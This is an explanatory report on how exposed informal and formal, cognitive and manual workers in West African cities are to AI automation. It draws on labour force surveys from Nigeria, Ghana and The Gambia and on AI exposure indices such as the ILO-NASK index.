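# Which workers in informal urban economies are exposed to AI automation

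## Informal work, exposure to AI, and the two claims to be tested

Informal employment is work that gives the worker no legal or social protection through the job. A woman who sells fried yam from a roadside stall in Accra works informally, and so does a night guard whose employer pays him in cash and never enrolled him in a pension. More than half of the world's workers are employed informally, including the majority in most West African cities.

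Two kinds of artificial intelligence could change informal work. Generative AI, best known from chatbots built on language models, produces text, images, speech or code. AI can also steer machines that act in the physical world, such as self-driving vehicles and warehouse robots. People disagree about whom these technologies will hurt first in poor cities. Some claim that manual informal workers such as porters and drivers will lose their livelihoods first, while others claim that people with contracts and desk jobs will.

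### Who counts as informal

Labour statisticians define informal jobs separately from informal businesses. The current definition of an informal job comes from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians, which sets standards for national statistical offices. In 2023 it defined informal employment as any activity for pay or profit that formal arrangements do not cover "in law or in practice". Formal arrangements include labour law, social security, income tax and commercial law. The words "in practice" make a worker informal if she has legal rights that nobody honours. WIEGO, a network that does research and advocacy for informal workers, publishes the wording with a commentary.

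*Portraits of informality*, a chapter by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes how statisticians at the International Labour Organization (ILO) use simple survey questions to identify informal workers. For employees, they check whether the employer pays social security contributions. If the survey has no answer to that, they check whether the employee gets paid annual and sick leave. Self-employed people have informal jobs if their businesses are informal. Unpaid family helpers always count as informal.

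The informal sector is a narrower category that covers only businesses. These are private firms that are unregistered or very small, are not legally separate from their owners, and do not keep full accounts for the tax office, such as a backyard tailoring workshop with two apprentices. An own-account worker is a self-employed person with no regular employees, such as a motorcycle taxi rider who owns his bike. Nearly 90 per cent of own-account workers operate informally, according to the OECD's *Informality and Globalisation*, but a rider who registers his business can be an own-account worker with a formal job.

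People often confuse the informal sector with informal employment. Lennon (2026), in the UN News article *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, put 2.1 billion people "in the informal sector", but that number is the ILO's projection of everyone in informal employment in 2026. In 2019, according to the OECD, only 79.2 per cent of informal workers worked in the informal sector. Another 11.3 per cent were employees of formal firms, many of them undeclared, and 1.3 per cent were domestic workers in private households. The distinction matters for AI exposure because an undeclared clerk in a registered company may do the same computer work as a declared colleague. Own-account workers made up 46.6 per cent of all informal workers and employees 34.5 per cent, so a large minority have an employer who could replace them with a machine.

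### How many, and in which countries

Informal jobs made up 57.9 per cent of employment worldwide in 2025, a share that has barely changed since 2015, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. An ILO research brief of October 2026, summarised in Africapreneurs' *75% of Africa's Trade Jobs Are Still Informal* (2026), put the share in Africa at 85 per cent. In sub-Saharan Africa, the share is nearly nine in ten.

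The informal employment rate falls as countries get richer, and most of the drop comes in the upper half of the income scale. The ILO's *Employment and Social Trends 2026* puts the rate at 90.2 per cent in low-income countries, 83.4 per cent in lower-middle-income countries and 53 per cent in upper-middle-income countries, according to Macao News' *Global employment outlook marred by stalled progress and looming risks*. The OECD puts it at 15.9 per cent in high-income countries, as of 2019.

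Our World in Data's *Share of workers in informal employment* (2026) warns that figures based on the newer international definitions are not fully comparable with those based on the older ones. One reason is that the newer standard no longer counts a family that grows food only to feed itself as employed. Countries are adopting the standard at different speeds, and a country's informal employment rate can fall when it switches, even if no one's work has changed.

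"Low-income" also has an exact meaning. The World Bank sorts countries each July by gross national income per person. Under the current limits in Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026), low-income countries had 1,175 US dollars or less per person in 2025, and lower-middle-income countries had between 1,176 and 4,635. In West Africa, the July 2026 list reproduced in *World Bank Economy Classification by Country* (2026) classes Burkina Faso, The Gambia, Guinea-Bissau, Liberia, Mali, Niger and Sierra Leone as low-income, and Nigeria, Ghana, Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Guinea, Senegal and Togo as lower-middle-income.

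Taken strictly, a claim about cities in low-income countries would leave out Lagos, Accra, Abidjan and Dakar. It makes more sense to use "low-income cities" for those in both low-income and lower-middle-income countries, because the two groups have similar informality rates and the border between them depends partly on measurement. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) explains that Togo crossed this border in 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 per cent, which raised its estimated income per person.

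National rates overstate informality in capital cities because rural workers are more likely to be informal. The OECD puts the worldwide rates at 82 per cent for rural workers and 43 per cent for urban workers. The African total includes many farmers, about 98 per cent of whom are informal. The worldwide urban rate is also a poor guide to Lagos or Niamey, since it includes cities in Europe and Japan. National figures are still used for cities because the data come mainly from household surveys run by national statistical offices, which usually design their samples to describe the country and its broad regions. The sample from any one city may be too small to support an estimate, especially for a single occupation.

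### Jobs as bundles of tasks

An older way of modelling technology treats the whole economy as a single formula, $Y = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, where output $Y$ depends on capital $K$, labour $L$ and the state of technology $A$. Workers always receive the share $1-\alpha$ of all income, however good the technology gets, so progress raises wages and leaves nobody out of work. *AI and jobs* (del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, 2025), a review co-written by three ILO economists, explains why economists found this too restrictive. Labour's share of income has fallen in rich countries since the 1980s. More flexible formulas let the ease of swapping workers for machines vary. Where swapping is easy, as with cashiers and self-checkout machines, a small improvement in the machine can move a lot of work away from people. Where the machine assists the worker, as an autopilot assists a pilot, a better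 machine makes the worker more valuable.

The task approach applies the same question to the tasks that make up a job, of which a technology usually takes over only some. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, the effect on employment then depends on three things. The technology may do tasks that people used to do, which reduces the need for workers. It may make the product cheaper, so that customers buy more of it or spend the savings elsewhere, which increases the need for workers. And it may create new tasks, such as labelling data to train AI systems.

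How automation affects wages depends on which tasks it replaces. If it replaces the simple parts of a job, workers who can do the difficult parts can become scarcer and better paid. If it replaces the expert part, more people can do the job and pay tends to fall.

### One job, four terms

Four terms in this literature are easy to confuse, and the job of a hypothetical bank clerk in Accra shows clearly how they differ. She counts cash, checks identity documents, types account forms, answers questions about balances and fees, and calms customers whose transfers have gone missing.

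Her job is exposed to generative AI to the extent that current technology could do or change these tasks. A language model with access to the bank's records could read the forms and answer most of the questions, but it could not hand over banknotes. Her exposure is the same even if her bank has never bought such a system. As del Rio-Chanona and colleagues stress, exposure measures describe what is technically feasible and leave out the economic, legal and social factors that determine how likely adoption is, and how fast.

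Automation begins when a bank installs a system that handles the forms a bank worker used to process, so they no longer reach her desk. Her job would have automation exposure, the stronger kind of exposure, if the technology could do most of its tasks.

Augmentation means that she keeps working and gets more done, or does the work better. If software did her typing and drafted her replies, she might serve thirty customers a day instead of twenty. Automating a few of her tasks augments her, so the two words can describe the same change, with "automation" referring to the tasks and "augmentation" to the worker.

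Displacement is a loss of jobs or income, or of hiring that would otherwise have happened, because technology does the work. Whether it happens depends on how much demand grows. If the branch has six clerks who serve 120 people a day, and each becomes able to serve thirty, four clerks are enough and the other two are no longer needed unless more people come in. If labour were the bank's only cost and it passed on every saving, a rise in output per clerk by a factor of $a$ would cut the price by the same factor. Sales would then grow by a factor of $a^{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by one per cent. The number of clerks the bank needs would change by a factor of $a^{\varepsilon-1}$.

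Here $a$ is 1.5. With $\varepsilon = 1$, the branch gets 180 customers and keeps all six clerks. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it gets about 147 and needs five. It hires more clerks only if $\varepsilon$ is above 1. A real bank has other costs and may keep part of the saving as profit, which makes the outcome for clerks worse than the one calculated here.

The fifth or sixth clerk may never be dismissed, either. The bank can instead leave a post unfilled when someone retires, and the loss then falls on a graduate who would have been hired. Own-account workers have no employer to dismiss them. A man who types letters for a fee at a kiosk is displaced by gradually losing customers, even while he continues to open the kiosk every day.

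### Stating the claims so that they could fail

The manual-informal claim holds that in low-income cities AI will first displace manual informal workers, such as porters, motorcycle taxi riders, building labourers and cleaners. It is appealing partly because these workers have no contract or severance pay to slow their displacement. The cognitive-formal claim holds that AI will first displace people who work mainly with information and language in formal jobs, such as clerks, bookkeepers and call-centre agents. It is appealing because generative AI handles text and speech and needs no new machinery in an office that already has computers.

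Stated loosely, both claims are nearly impossible to refute. Testing them requires specifying a place and a period and counting only losses that AI causes directly. A fall in bank hiring during a currency crisis, for example, is not evidence for or against either claim. A market trader who earns less because clerks displaced by AI have set up stalls beside hers has also been harmed by AI, but no technology does her work. Counting her would make the manual-informal claim true only because AI had displaced formal cognitive workers.

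Then there is the word "first", which can mean earliest in time or largest in number of people.

If the claims are about who is affected first, the cognitive-formal claim is false if machines cut the earnings of riders or porters in a city before AI has cut hiring or pay among that city's formal office workers. The manual-informal claim is false if the reverse happens. If the claims are about how many workers are affected, testing them requires a date, such as 2035, and a count of displaced workers in each group. The manual-informal claim is then false if AI has displaced fewer manual informal workers than formal cognitive workers by that date, regardless of which group was affected first.

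The group displaced first can easily differ from the group with the most people displaced, because the groups differ so much in size. Suppose a city has 700,000 manual informal workers and 100,000 formal cognitive ones. If AI displaces a fifth of the office workers within five years, 20,000 people lose their work. If machines then displace 3% of the manual informal workers over the following decade, another 21,000 do. The cognitive-formal claim would be right about timing and the manual-informal claim right about numbers, so people who argue over which is correct may not disagree at all. Each office worker's risk would still have been nearly seven times that of a manual informal worker.

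### The workers both claims leave out

Each claim conflates two distinctions. A job is formal or informal depending on its legal and social protection, and cognitive or manual depending on the tasks the worker does. Together, these distinctions give four groups of workers, and the claims compare only two of them.

| | Cognitive work | Manual work |
|---|---|---|
| **Formal employment** | Bank clerks, accountants, call-centre agents, civil servants | Factory machine operators, dock workers, company drivers, hospital cleaners on staff contracts |
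| **Informal employment** | Typing-bureau operators, private tutors, online freelancers, undeclared bookkeepers | Porters, motorcycle taxi riders, bricklayers, domestic workers |

Informal cognitive work is the hardest case for both claims. Typing bureaus, small shops often found near a university or a court, charge by the page to type and print letters, applications and theses. Tutors teach schoolchildren in the evening for cash. Freelancers write, translate or design for foreign clients through online platforms, and many have no formal status in any country. This work consists of handling language and information, so generative AI can affect it as directly as it affects a bank clerk's work, but these workers have no more protection than a porter. If they lose income first, both claims are wrong about timing.

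The informal cognitive cell is smaller than the informal manual one, but it is still substantial. People Matters' *Nearly 58% of global workforce still trapped in informal employment* reports an ILO analysis that found informal jobs among managers, professionals and highly educated workers, and informality rates above 50 per cent in the public sectors of Cambodia and Timor-Leste. According to the OECD, 69.8 per cent of temporary employees worldwide were informal in 2019, compared with 15.6 per cent of permanent full-time employees. Even a bank clerk belongs in this cell if she works through a labour contractor who pays no social security for her. An office can therefore cut informal cognitive workers before it cuts permanent staff, and a study that looks only at formal payrolls would miss those job losses.

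Formal manual work complicates the manual-informal claim in a similar way. A port operator or bottling plant has enough capital and repetitive work to make a robot worth considering, while a man with a handcart rarely has an employer who could buy a robot. Machines might therefore affect dock workers and packers years before they affect street workers.

Market traders are hard to place in either group. They do manual work when they carry and lay out goods, but they also bargain, remember who owes them money and judge what will sell next week. A hawker who walks between cars all day is closer to a porter, while a cloth wholesaler who spends the day on the phone is closer to a clerk. Trade employs so many people in West African cities that how traders are classified can determine which kind of informal work looks larger.

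## Labour surveys: what people in West African cities do for a living

Household surveys are the best guide to the size of the four groups. Interviewers visit a sample of homes and ask each adult what work they did in the past seven days. Nigeria, Ghana and The Gambia have published results since 2024 under broadly the same international rules. Their reports break informality down by sex, schooling or industry but not by occupation, so estimating the size of the four groups takes some arithmetic and several assumptions.

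### The surveys and their headline results

Nigeria's latest figures, for April to June 2024, come from the National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigeria Labour Force Report Statistics 2024-Q2* (2024). The bureau aims to reach 8,880 households a quarter across all 36 states and the capital territory. Each team spends a week in one small area and interviews from Wednesday to Sunday, so that it can speak to people who work on weekdays instead of relying on a relative's answers. In that quarter, 93.0 per cent of workers had informal jobs. The share was 90.0 per cent in towns and 97.5 per cent in the countryside. Among urban workers, 20.3 per cent were employees, and the rest worked for themselves or in a family business.

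For Ghana, the Ghana Statistical Service's *Quarterly Labour Force Survey (QLFS) Report* covers the first three quarters of 2025. Its staff drew 1,160 small areas from the 2021 census, with larger areas more likely to be drawn, and then 12 households in each. They collected no labour data in the first quarter, so they estimated its figures as the midpoint between the quarters on either side. The service's headline finding, that employment grew by over 330,000 between the first and third quarters, relies on that estimate. Between the second and third quarters, both of which it surveyed, employment fell by about 25,000.

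The Ghanaian report does not include an informality rate. Its closest measure is vulnerable employment, which covers own-account workers and unpaid family helpers but not employees without social security. In the third quarter of 2025, 63.6 per cent of urban workers were in vulnerable employment.

The Gambia Bureau of Statistics' *The Gambia Labour Market* (2026), the most recent of the three, covers the first quarter of 2026. It puts informal employment at 85.8 per cent of all employment nationally, 83.1 per cent in towns and 91.2 per cent in rural areas.

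These are all English-speaking countries. The eight members of the West African monetary union, including Senegal, Côte d'Ivoire and Mali, ran a joint survey of employment and the informal sector in 2017 and 2018, but its results are too old to describe work in Dakar or Abidjan now.

Informal work is less common in the biggest cities than in urban areas generally. The National Bureau of Statistics' *Nigeria Labour Force Survey Annual Report 2023* counts about 6.1 million workers in Lagos State, of whom about 4.6 million were informal. That is roughly three in four, compared with about nine in ten across urban Nigeria. Employees made up 33.8 per cent of Lagos workers, the highest share of any state. Similarly, in Ghana, vulnerable employment in the towns of the Greater Accra region was 50.9 per cent, nearly 13 points below the urban average.

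### What people in towns do

The Ghanaian survey has the fullest breakdown of urban work. It sorts people by main job into the broadest groups of the International Standard Classification of Occupations (ISCO). These are the percentages of urban workers in each group in the third quarter of 2025.

| Occupation group | All | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 4.1 |
| Professionals (teachers, nurses, accountants) | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.8 |
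| Technicians and associate professionals | 2.2 | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| Clerical support workers | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Service and sales workers (traders, cooks, hairdressers, guards) | 34.4 | 49.7 | 14.6 |
| Skilled farm and fishery workers | 18.3 | 14.1 | 23.7 |
| Craft workers (tailors, masons, mechanics) | 19.3 | 17.1 | 22.1 |
| Drivers and machine operators | 5.7 | 0.5 | 12.4 |
| Elementary occupations (porters, cleaners, labourers) | 7.1 | 6.7 | 7.5 |

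The first four groups work mainly with information and language. Together they make up about 15 per cent of urban workers (19 per cent of men and 12 per cent of women). Only one worker in forty is a clerk, the job that office software has traditionally targeted.

Half of urban women work in service and sales, and women make up about 81% of workers in those jobs. Almost all drivers are men. Self-driving vehicles would therefore mainly reduce men's incomes, while software that changed how people buy and sell would mostly affect women.

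The industry figures for Ghana are close to those for Nigeria. The National Bureau of Statistics publishes the urban share of each Nigerian industry but not the mix of industries in towns, which has to be calculated. Trade employs 27.5 per cent of all Nigerian workers. In towns live 65.5 per cent of people in trade and 56.9 per cent of all workers, so trade's share of urban workers is 27.5 × 65.5 / 56.9, or about 32 per cent. The last column below shows the results of the same calculation for the other industries.

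| Industry | Urban Ghana, 2025 (%) | Urban Nigeria, 2023 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Trade and vehicle repair | 28 | 32 |
| Farming and fishing | 19 | 17 |
| Manufacturing | 14 | 15 |
| Food and lodging | 7 | 6 |
| Construction | 6 | 5 |
| Education | 6 | 5 |
| Transport and storage | 4 | 5 |
| Finance, information and communication | 2 | 1 |

In Ghana's towns, women in manufacturing outnumber men by more than two to one, and much of the work is probably dressmaking and food processing in small workshops rather than factory work. A sixth or more of these urban workers farm, which few people in central Lagos or Accra do, because "urban" includes small towns with fields around them.

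Informality varies little across these industries. The Gambia Bureau of Statistics puts it at 98.1 per cent in construction, 97.7 per cent in agriculture, 93.6 per cent in food and lodging and 91.5 per cent in trade. The formal jobs must therefore be mostly in government, schools, banks and larger companies.

### How informality falls with schooling

Informality varies far more with education than with sex or place. In The Gambia, more than 92 per cent of workers with low education are informal, compared with 37.0 per cent of those with higher education. The rate for women is only five points higher than for men (88.7 against 83.6 per cent). In Nigerian towns the gap between the sexes is nearly nine points.

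The Nigerian figures cover more levels of schooling, but the bureau's chart has two problems. It shows one series for all workers and another that excludes agriculture, though its title mentions only the second. The report's annex clearly separates the two. For the top schooling group outside agriculture, the chart gives 14.7 per cent, which is the rate for men, instead of 17.2 per cent, the rate for both sexes.

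| Level of schooling, as labelled | Informal, all workers (%) | Informal, without agriculture (%) | Probable true level |
|---|---|---|---|
| No formal education | 99.0 | 98.4 | No formal education |
| Primary | 97.9 | 97.0 | Primary |
| Lower secondary | 94.7 | 93.4 | Secondary |
| Upper secondary | 67.1 | 62.8 | Post-secondary |
| Post-secondary | 26.6 | 17.2 | Postgraduate |

The last column is an inference, and it changes the results considerably. The labels on the bottom three rows seem to be one step too low. According to the National Bureau of Statistics' annual report for 2023, about 13 per cent of workers had been educated beyond secondary school. If only 26.6 per cent of them were informal, the national rate could not be higher than about 88 per cent, whatever the split between lower and upper secondary, but the bureau reports 93.0. If the five rows are instead the five levels used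 in the annual report, which end with post-secondary and postgraduate, their average weighted by the 2023 numbers of workers is 92.8 per cent, almost exactly the published rate. The same relabelling also comes close to the published share of employees, and it would explain why the top row has no figures for people aged 15 to 24, since hardly anyone that young has finished a postgraduate degree.

If this is right, about two-thirds of working Nigerians with a diploma or first degree are in informal jobs, rather than a quarter. The share in informal work changes little with education up to the end of secondary school. It is nearly 30 percentage points lower among people with a post-secondary qualification, and another 40 points lower among the few with postgraduate degrees. Many people trained for office work would already be outside formal employment before AI has displaced anyone.

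### What different jobs pay

The Nigerian and Ghanaian reports have no earnings tables, so this section uses earnings data from The Gambia in place of both. The Gambia Bureau of Statistics reports average monthly income in dalasi, each worth between one and two US cents.

| Group of workers | Mean monthly income (dalasi) |
|---|---|
| Formal workers | 12,753 |
| Informal workers | 5,262 |
| Public-sector employees | 15,095 |
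| Private-sector employees | 7,942 |
| All employees | 9,455 |
| Self-employed | 4,609 |
| Men | 8,099 |
| Women | 3,875 |
| Urban workers | 6,920 |
| Rural workers | 4,947 |

Formal workers earn about 2.4 times as much as informal workers on average, so losing a formal job removes far more spending from a city than losing an informal one. On these averages, formal workers make up 14 per cent of the workforce but take home nearly 30 per cent of all earnings.

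Half of all workers earn 3,000 dalasi a month or less. The mean is 6,238, more than twice as much, because a few high earners pull it up. Gambians usually work 44 hours a week, and 39.2 per cent work 49 hours or more, so short hours do not seem to be the main reason for low pay. The bureau warns that self-employed people may misreport their income. A trader who keeps no accounts has to guess her profit, and she may have reasons to understate it to a government interviewer.

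Much of the higher pay associated with formal clerks goes to government employees. Private employees earn an average of 7,942 dalasi, which is closer to what informal workers earn than to what civil servants earn.

### Informal office workers and formal manual workers

The surveys do not report informality by occupation, but subtraction gives a minimum size for the two groups that the rival claims leave out. In Nigeria in 2023, managers, professionals, technicians and clerks made up 10.2 per cent of workers, or about 8.6 million people. Even if they had held all of the country's roughly 6.6 million formal jobs, about two million of them, nearly a quarter, would still have been informal.

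The real number of informal cognitive workers must be higher, because some formal workers, such as soldiers, factory workers and hospital cleaners, do manual work. If a quarter of formal jobs were manual, about 3.6 million cognitive workers, or 42 per cent, would be informal. Even among Nigerian employees, only 26.3 per cent were entitled to a pension or health insurance through their jobs.

The pattern is similar in The Gambia, where 63.5 per cent of employees are informal. The informal sector accounts for 75.9 per cent of employment and informal employment for 85.8 per cent, so at least 9.9 per cent of workers have informal jobs outside the informal sector.

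A similar subtraction gives a minimum number of formal manual workers in Ghana's towns. In the third quarter of 2025, the towns had about 1.5 million permanent employees and 1.1 million people in the four cognitive groups. At least 380,000 permanent employees, a quarter of the total, must therefore have been selling, building, driving, guarding or cleaning. Permanent employment is the closest match to formal employment in the Ghanaian figures, though not every permanent job is formal.

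### A city of 1,000 workers

An imaginary city of 1,000 workers makes it easier to compare the sizes of the groups. It is based on the urban shares that the Ghana Statistical Service found in the third quarter of 2025 and on six assumptions.

1. Skilled farm workers, and a tiny number of people with no clear occupation, are left out, and the other groups scaled up to fill their places. Few people farm in a large city.
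2. Managers, professionals, technicians and clerks do cognitive work and everyone else does manual work, traders included.
3. Eight in ten workers are informal. That is a little above Lagos State's rate and a little below the rate in Gambian towns.
4. Of the cognitive workers, 37 per cent are informal, the Gambian rate for people with higher education. The same rate applies to each cognitive occupation.
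5. The remaining formal jobs are spread evenly over the manual occupations, which makes about one manual worker in ten formal.
6. Industry figures guide the splits inside the broad occupation groups. Education accounts for 70 of the 1,000 workers, for instance, counting its cleaners and office staff, so the city has 55 teachers. Trade accounts for 347 including mechanics and porters, so it has 300 traders and shop sellers. Construction accounts for 71 including labourers, so it has 60 building craft workers.

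| Occupation | Formal | Informal | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managers and officials | 23 | 14 | 37 |
| Teachers | 35 | 20 | 55 |
| Nurses, accountants and other professionals | 22 | 13 | 35 |
| Clerks, bookkeepers, typists and technicians | 36 | 21 | 57 |
| **All cognitive work** | **116** | **68** | **184** |
| Traders and shop sellers | 31 | 269 | 300 |
| Cooks, hairdressers, guards and other service workers | 13 | 109 | 122 |
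| Tailors, mechanics and other makers and repairers | 18 | 159 | 177 |
| Masons, carpenters and other building craft workers | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Drivers and machine operators | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Porters, cleaners, domestic workers and labourers | 9 | 78 | 87 |
| **All manual work** | **84** | **732** | **816** |

Informal manual workers outnumber formal cognitive workers by a little over six to one, close to the seven to one in the earlier example. But the usual claim about informal manual work applies to fewer people than the total of 732 suggests. Drivers, porters, cleaners and labourers in informal jobs come to 141. There are three times as many traders and people who make or repair things, and a machine that replaces drivers doesn't affect dressmakers' work.

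The fifth assumption is the least realistic in its detail, because a bottling plant is more likely to enrol its machine operators in social security than a tailor is to enrol herself. Changing this assumption would move people between the rows for manual work but would not change the four totals.

The fourth matters more. If cognitive workers had the Nigerian informality rate for people who probably have post-secondary education, 67.1 per cent, 123 of them would be informal and 61 formal. Typists, tutors and undeclared bookkeepers would then outnumber the office staff whom the cognitive-formal claim is about. Keeping the total at 200 formal jobs would require 139 formal manual workers, which seems high, so the true split for a coastal capital probably lies between the two versions.

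The results depend most on how traders are classified. If selling counted as cognitive work, informal cognitive workers would rise from 68 to 337 and informal manual workers would fall from 732 to 463. Survey data cannot show which classification is right, because occupation codes do not record how much of the day traders spend bargaining and how much they spend carrying goods.

### What the surveys miss

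The tables above cover only each person's main job, which the Nigerian bureau defines as the one that takes up the most time. A teacher who gives private lessons in the evening is counted only as a teacher, so if chatbots took away her private pupils, she would lose income but no published figure would change. Second jobs probably matter especially for informal cognitive work, since tutoring, translation and typing are easy to do after hours, so the figure of 68 informal cognitive workers in the imaginary city may well be too low.

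The published occupation groups are also very broad, because the offices report only the first digit of ISCO codes, which have up to four. A security guard, a hairdresser and a cloth wholesaler with a market stall all fall under service and sales. Street hawkers who do not sell food are classed under elementary occupations, so two women selling the same plastic bowls can be in different groups if one has a stall and the other walks.

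Publishing more detailed occupation codes would not solve the problem, because the samples are small. Assuming one or two workers per household, the Ghanaian sample contains between 200 and 400 urban clerks for the whole country. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the estimated number of urban clerks rose by 7 per cent and the number of urban technicians fell by 8 per cent. Changes of that size in three months are probably mostly due to chance, and they are as large as any early effect of AI one might hope to detect.

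Figures for job status are no steadier. Ghana's count of people who run a company with no employees fell from 2.1 million to 0.7 million in one quarter, while its count of own-account workers in household businesses rose by nearly a million. It is more likely that interviewers or respondents changed how they answered the question than that so many people changed how they worked.

Anyone who worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in the past week counts as employed, and this one-hour rule has the largest consequences for testing the claims. The Guardian Nigeria's *What is the unemployment rate in Nigeria?* gives the example of a motorcycle taxi rider who counts as employed after making three trips on a Tuesday and finding no other work all week. Until 2022 Nigeria required 20 hours, and its unemployment rate was 33.3 per cent at the end of 2020. Under the new rule it was 5.3 per cent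 two years later, and Nigeria's statistics bureau warns against comparing the two.

A bank clerk who loses her job and sells phone credit for an afternoon is therefore never counted as unemployed. Her displacement would show up only as a fall in the share of employees, or as a move from clerical work to sales. Nigeria's quarterly report has no breakdown by occupation, and its share of employees varies a good deal for reasons other than AI. It fell from 16.0 to 14.4 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2024.

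In 2023, unemployment was 9.4 per cent among Nigerians with post-secondary education and 3.2 per cent among those with no schooling, according to the National Bureau of Statistics. A likely reason is that graduates' families can support them while they wait for a suitable job. If firms stopped hiring junior office staff, graduate unemployment might be the first measure to rise.

Ghana and Nigeria also define unemployment differently. The Ghana Statistical Service's *Quarterly Labour Statistics*, which covers 2022 to 2024, counts people without work as unemployed if they are available for work, even if they have given up looking. Nigeria counts only those who are looking. This is one reason why Ghana's rate was 13.1 per cent at the end of 2024 and Nigeria's latest is 4.3 per cent, and why comparing the two rates does little to show which country has more people in need of a job.

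The largest gaps in the survey record come from infrequent surveys and missing releases. Ghana held only one stand-alone labour force survey, in 2015, between independence and the start of its quarterly series in 2022. Nigeria published no unemployment figures between March 2021 and March 2023, according to BusinessDay, and none after 25 November 2024, when it released those for the second quarter of that year. An official at the national statistics bureau, speaking anonymously, blamed the government's failure to release the capital funds that pay for the survey. The Guardian Nigeria found no newer release by August 2026. In October, the head of a national labour institute said the bureau's unemployment figure was stable at 5 per cent, according to *Unemployment has dropped to 5% under Tinubu* (Okogba, 2026). The bureau's last published figure was 4.3 per cent, and its series last stood at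 5.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2023.

Nigeria's most recent data on its workers are more than two years old. They show who was doing which kind of work when generative AI was still new to most offices, but not what has happened to those workers since.

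## Exposure indices: which occupations generative AI can reach

Survey tables count the clerks, traders and masons in a city but don't measure how much of their work a machine could do. To estimate that, researchers use an exposure index, which scores every occupation, and apply the scores to the survey counts. The best-known index from before chatbots ranked low-paid work among the most exposed, while indices built for generative AI rank most manual work among the least exposed.

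### Why the ranking reversed

Two Oxford researchers, Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, built that early index, which they circulated in 2013 and published in 2017. According to the ILO research brief *Workers’ exposure to AI* (2026), machine-learning experts judged whether computers could take over some whole occupations, and Frey and Osborne trained a statistical model on those judgements to predict the risk for the rest. They put 47 per cent of US jobs at high risk. *Interpreting AI Exposure Estimates* (Hurulle and Ekanayake, 2026), a policy note from the Asian think tank LIRNEasia, lists transport and logistics, office support and factory production as the main groups at risk.

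The World Bank's *World Development Report 2016* applied the same approach to developing countries and concluded that computers could technically take over about two-thirds of jobs there, though it expected low wages and slow adoption to reduce the effect. Since most people in poor countries do manual work, figures like these seemed to support the manual-informal claim.

Experts once assumed that AI could not do creative or social tasks, or any thinking that did not follow a routine. *Buffer or Bottleneck* (Gmyrek, Winkler and Garganta, 2024), a study of Latin America, explains what changed with an argument from the economist David Autor. Ordinary software can do only what a programmer can write down as rules, so it took over routine tasks. AI can also do tasks that people learn by practice, including some that doctors, lawyers and software engineers do.

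The change shows in how the scores relate to pay. The ILO brief reports a correlation of −0.56, on a scale from −1 to 1, between pay and Frey and Osborne's scores, which means that lower-paid occupations tend to score higher. For the 2023 scores from Eloundou and colleagues, a team led from OpenAI that asked people and a language model which tasks such a model could speed up, the correlation is 0.42, so better-paid occupations tend to score higher. The same pattern appears in Britain, where *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) places higher managers, professionals and technical staff at the 69th percentile of exposure on average, and machine operatives and labourers at the 14th.

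Frey and Osborne gave office and administrative support one of their highest scores, and clerks also top the ILO's newest list. Other occupations shifted more between the older and newer indices, with professionals and managers moving up and drivers, repairers and factory workers moving down. The claim that exposure is concentrated in cognitive, formal jobs therefore looks sound for clerks, whichever index one trusts.

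The two generations of indices also cover different technologies. Frey and Osborne considered any computer-controlled equipment, including vehicles, while the newer indices mostly cover software that handles language, images and code. A mason's low score on a generative AI index doesn't measure the threat to him from bricklaying machines, which depends on what the machines cost.

### How the ILO–NASK index works

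The ILO published its current index in May 2025 with NASK, a Polish research institute. The index scores ISCO occupations directly. *The Privilege of Exposure* (2026), a study of Indian graduates, notes that most other indices score US occupations, so researchers need a conversion table to match the scores to the codes that statistical offices elsewhere use.

The team began with tasks from Poland's national classification, which lists 29,753 tasks for about 2,500 occupations, because ISCO lists only 3,123 tasks for its 436 occupations, between four and fourteen each. According to Hurulle and Ekanayake, the team chose Poland because its economy shares features with both richer and poorer countries.

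*Generative AI and Jobs*, the study behind the index, next asked 1,640 workers how far generative AI could automate tasks from a sample of 2,861. They gave 52,558 ratings, about 18 for each task, which a smaller group of experts then reviewed over several rounds.

Finally, the team used two language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini, to extend these judgements from the Polish sample to the tasks in ISCO, and reconciled the two models' answers. Each ISCO task received a score from 0 (generative AI cannot do it) to 1 (generative AI can do all of it).

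An occupation's score is the average of its task scores. The ILO assigns the occupation to a band using both this average and the standard deviation, which measures how widely the task scores spread around the average. Suppose two jobs each have five tasks. The tasks score 0.35, 0.40, 0.40, 0.40 and 0.45 in the first job, and 0.10, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.80 in the second. Both jobs average 0.40, but the standard deviation is about 0.03 in the first and 0.30 in the second, where a chatbot could do most of two tasks and almost nothing of two others.

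The ILO's *How might generative AI impact different occupations?* defines six bands by combining the two measures.

| Band | Average score | Spread across tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low, since nearly all tasks score high |
| Gradient 3 | Above moderate | High |
| Gradient 2 | Moderate | High |
| Gradient 1 | Low | High, since a few tasks score well above the rest |
| Minimal exposure | Low | Moderate |
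| Not exposed | Low | Low |

The ILO counts a job as exposed if it falls in any of the four gradients. This definition is broad, because generative AI cannot do most of the tasks in a gradient 1 job. The technology could do most of the work only in gradient 4 jobs, though gradient 3 jobs come close.

### Results by income group and sex

About a quarter of the world's workers are in jobs exposed to generative AI. Across whole countries, the share is 34 per cent in high-income countries and 11 per cent in low-income ones. Many people in low-income countries work in farming occupations, which fall outside the exposure gradients, so the share in those countries' cities must be higher than 11 per cent.

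Women are more exposed than men, especially in the highest-risk category. UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025) reports that this category includes 4.7 per cent of women's jobs worldwide, against 2.4 per cent of men's. The ILO's *One in four jobs at risk of being transformed by GenAI* reports a wider gap in high-income countries, at 9.6 per cent against 3.5 per cent. The gap exists because women there hold most of the clerical jobs.

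Clerical work does not explain higher exposure among women in Ghana's towns, where it is slightly more common among men. If women in Accra are more exposed than men, it is because so many of them sell things for a living, and selling has a very different score from typing in the index.

### Thirteen urban jobs compared

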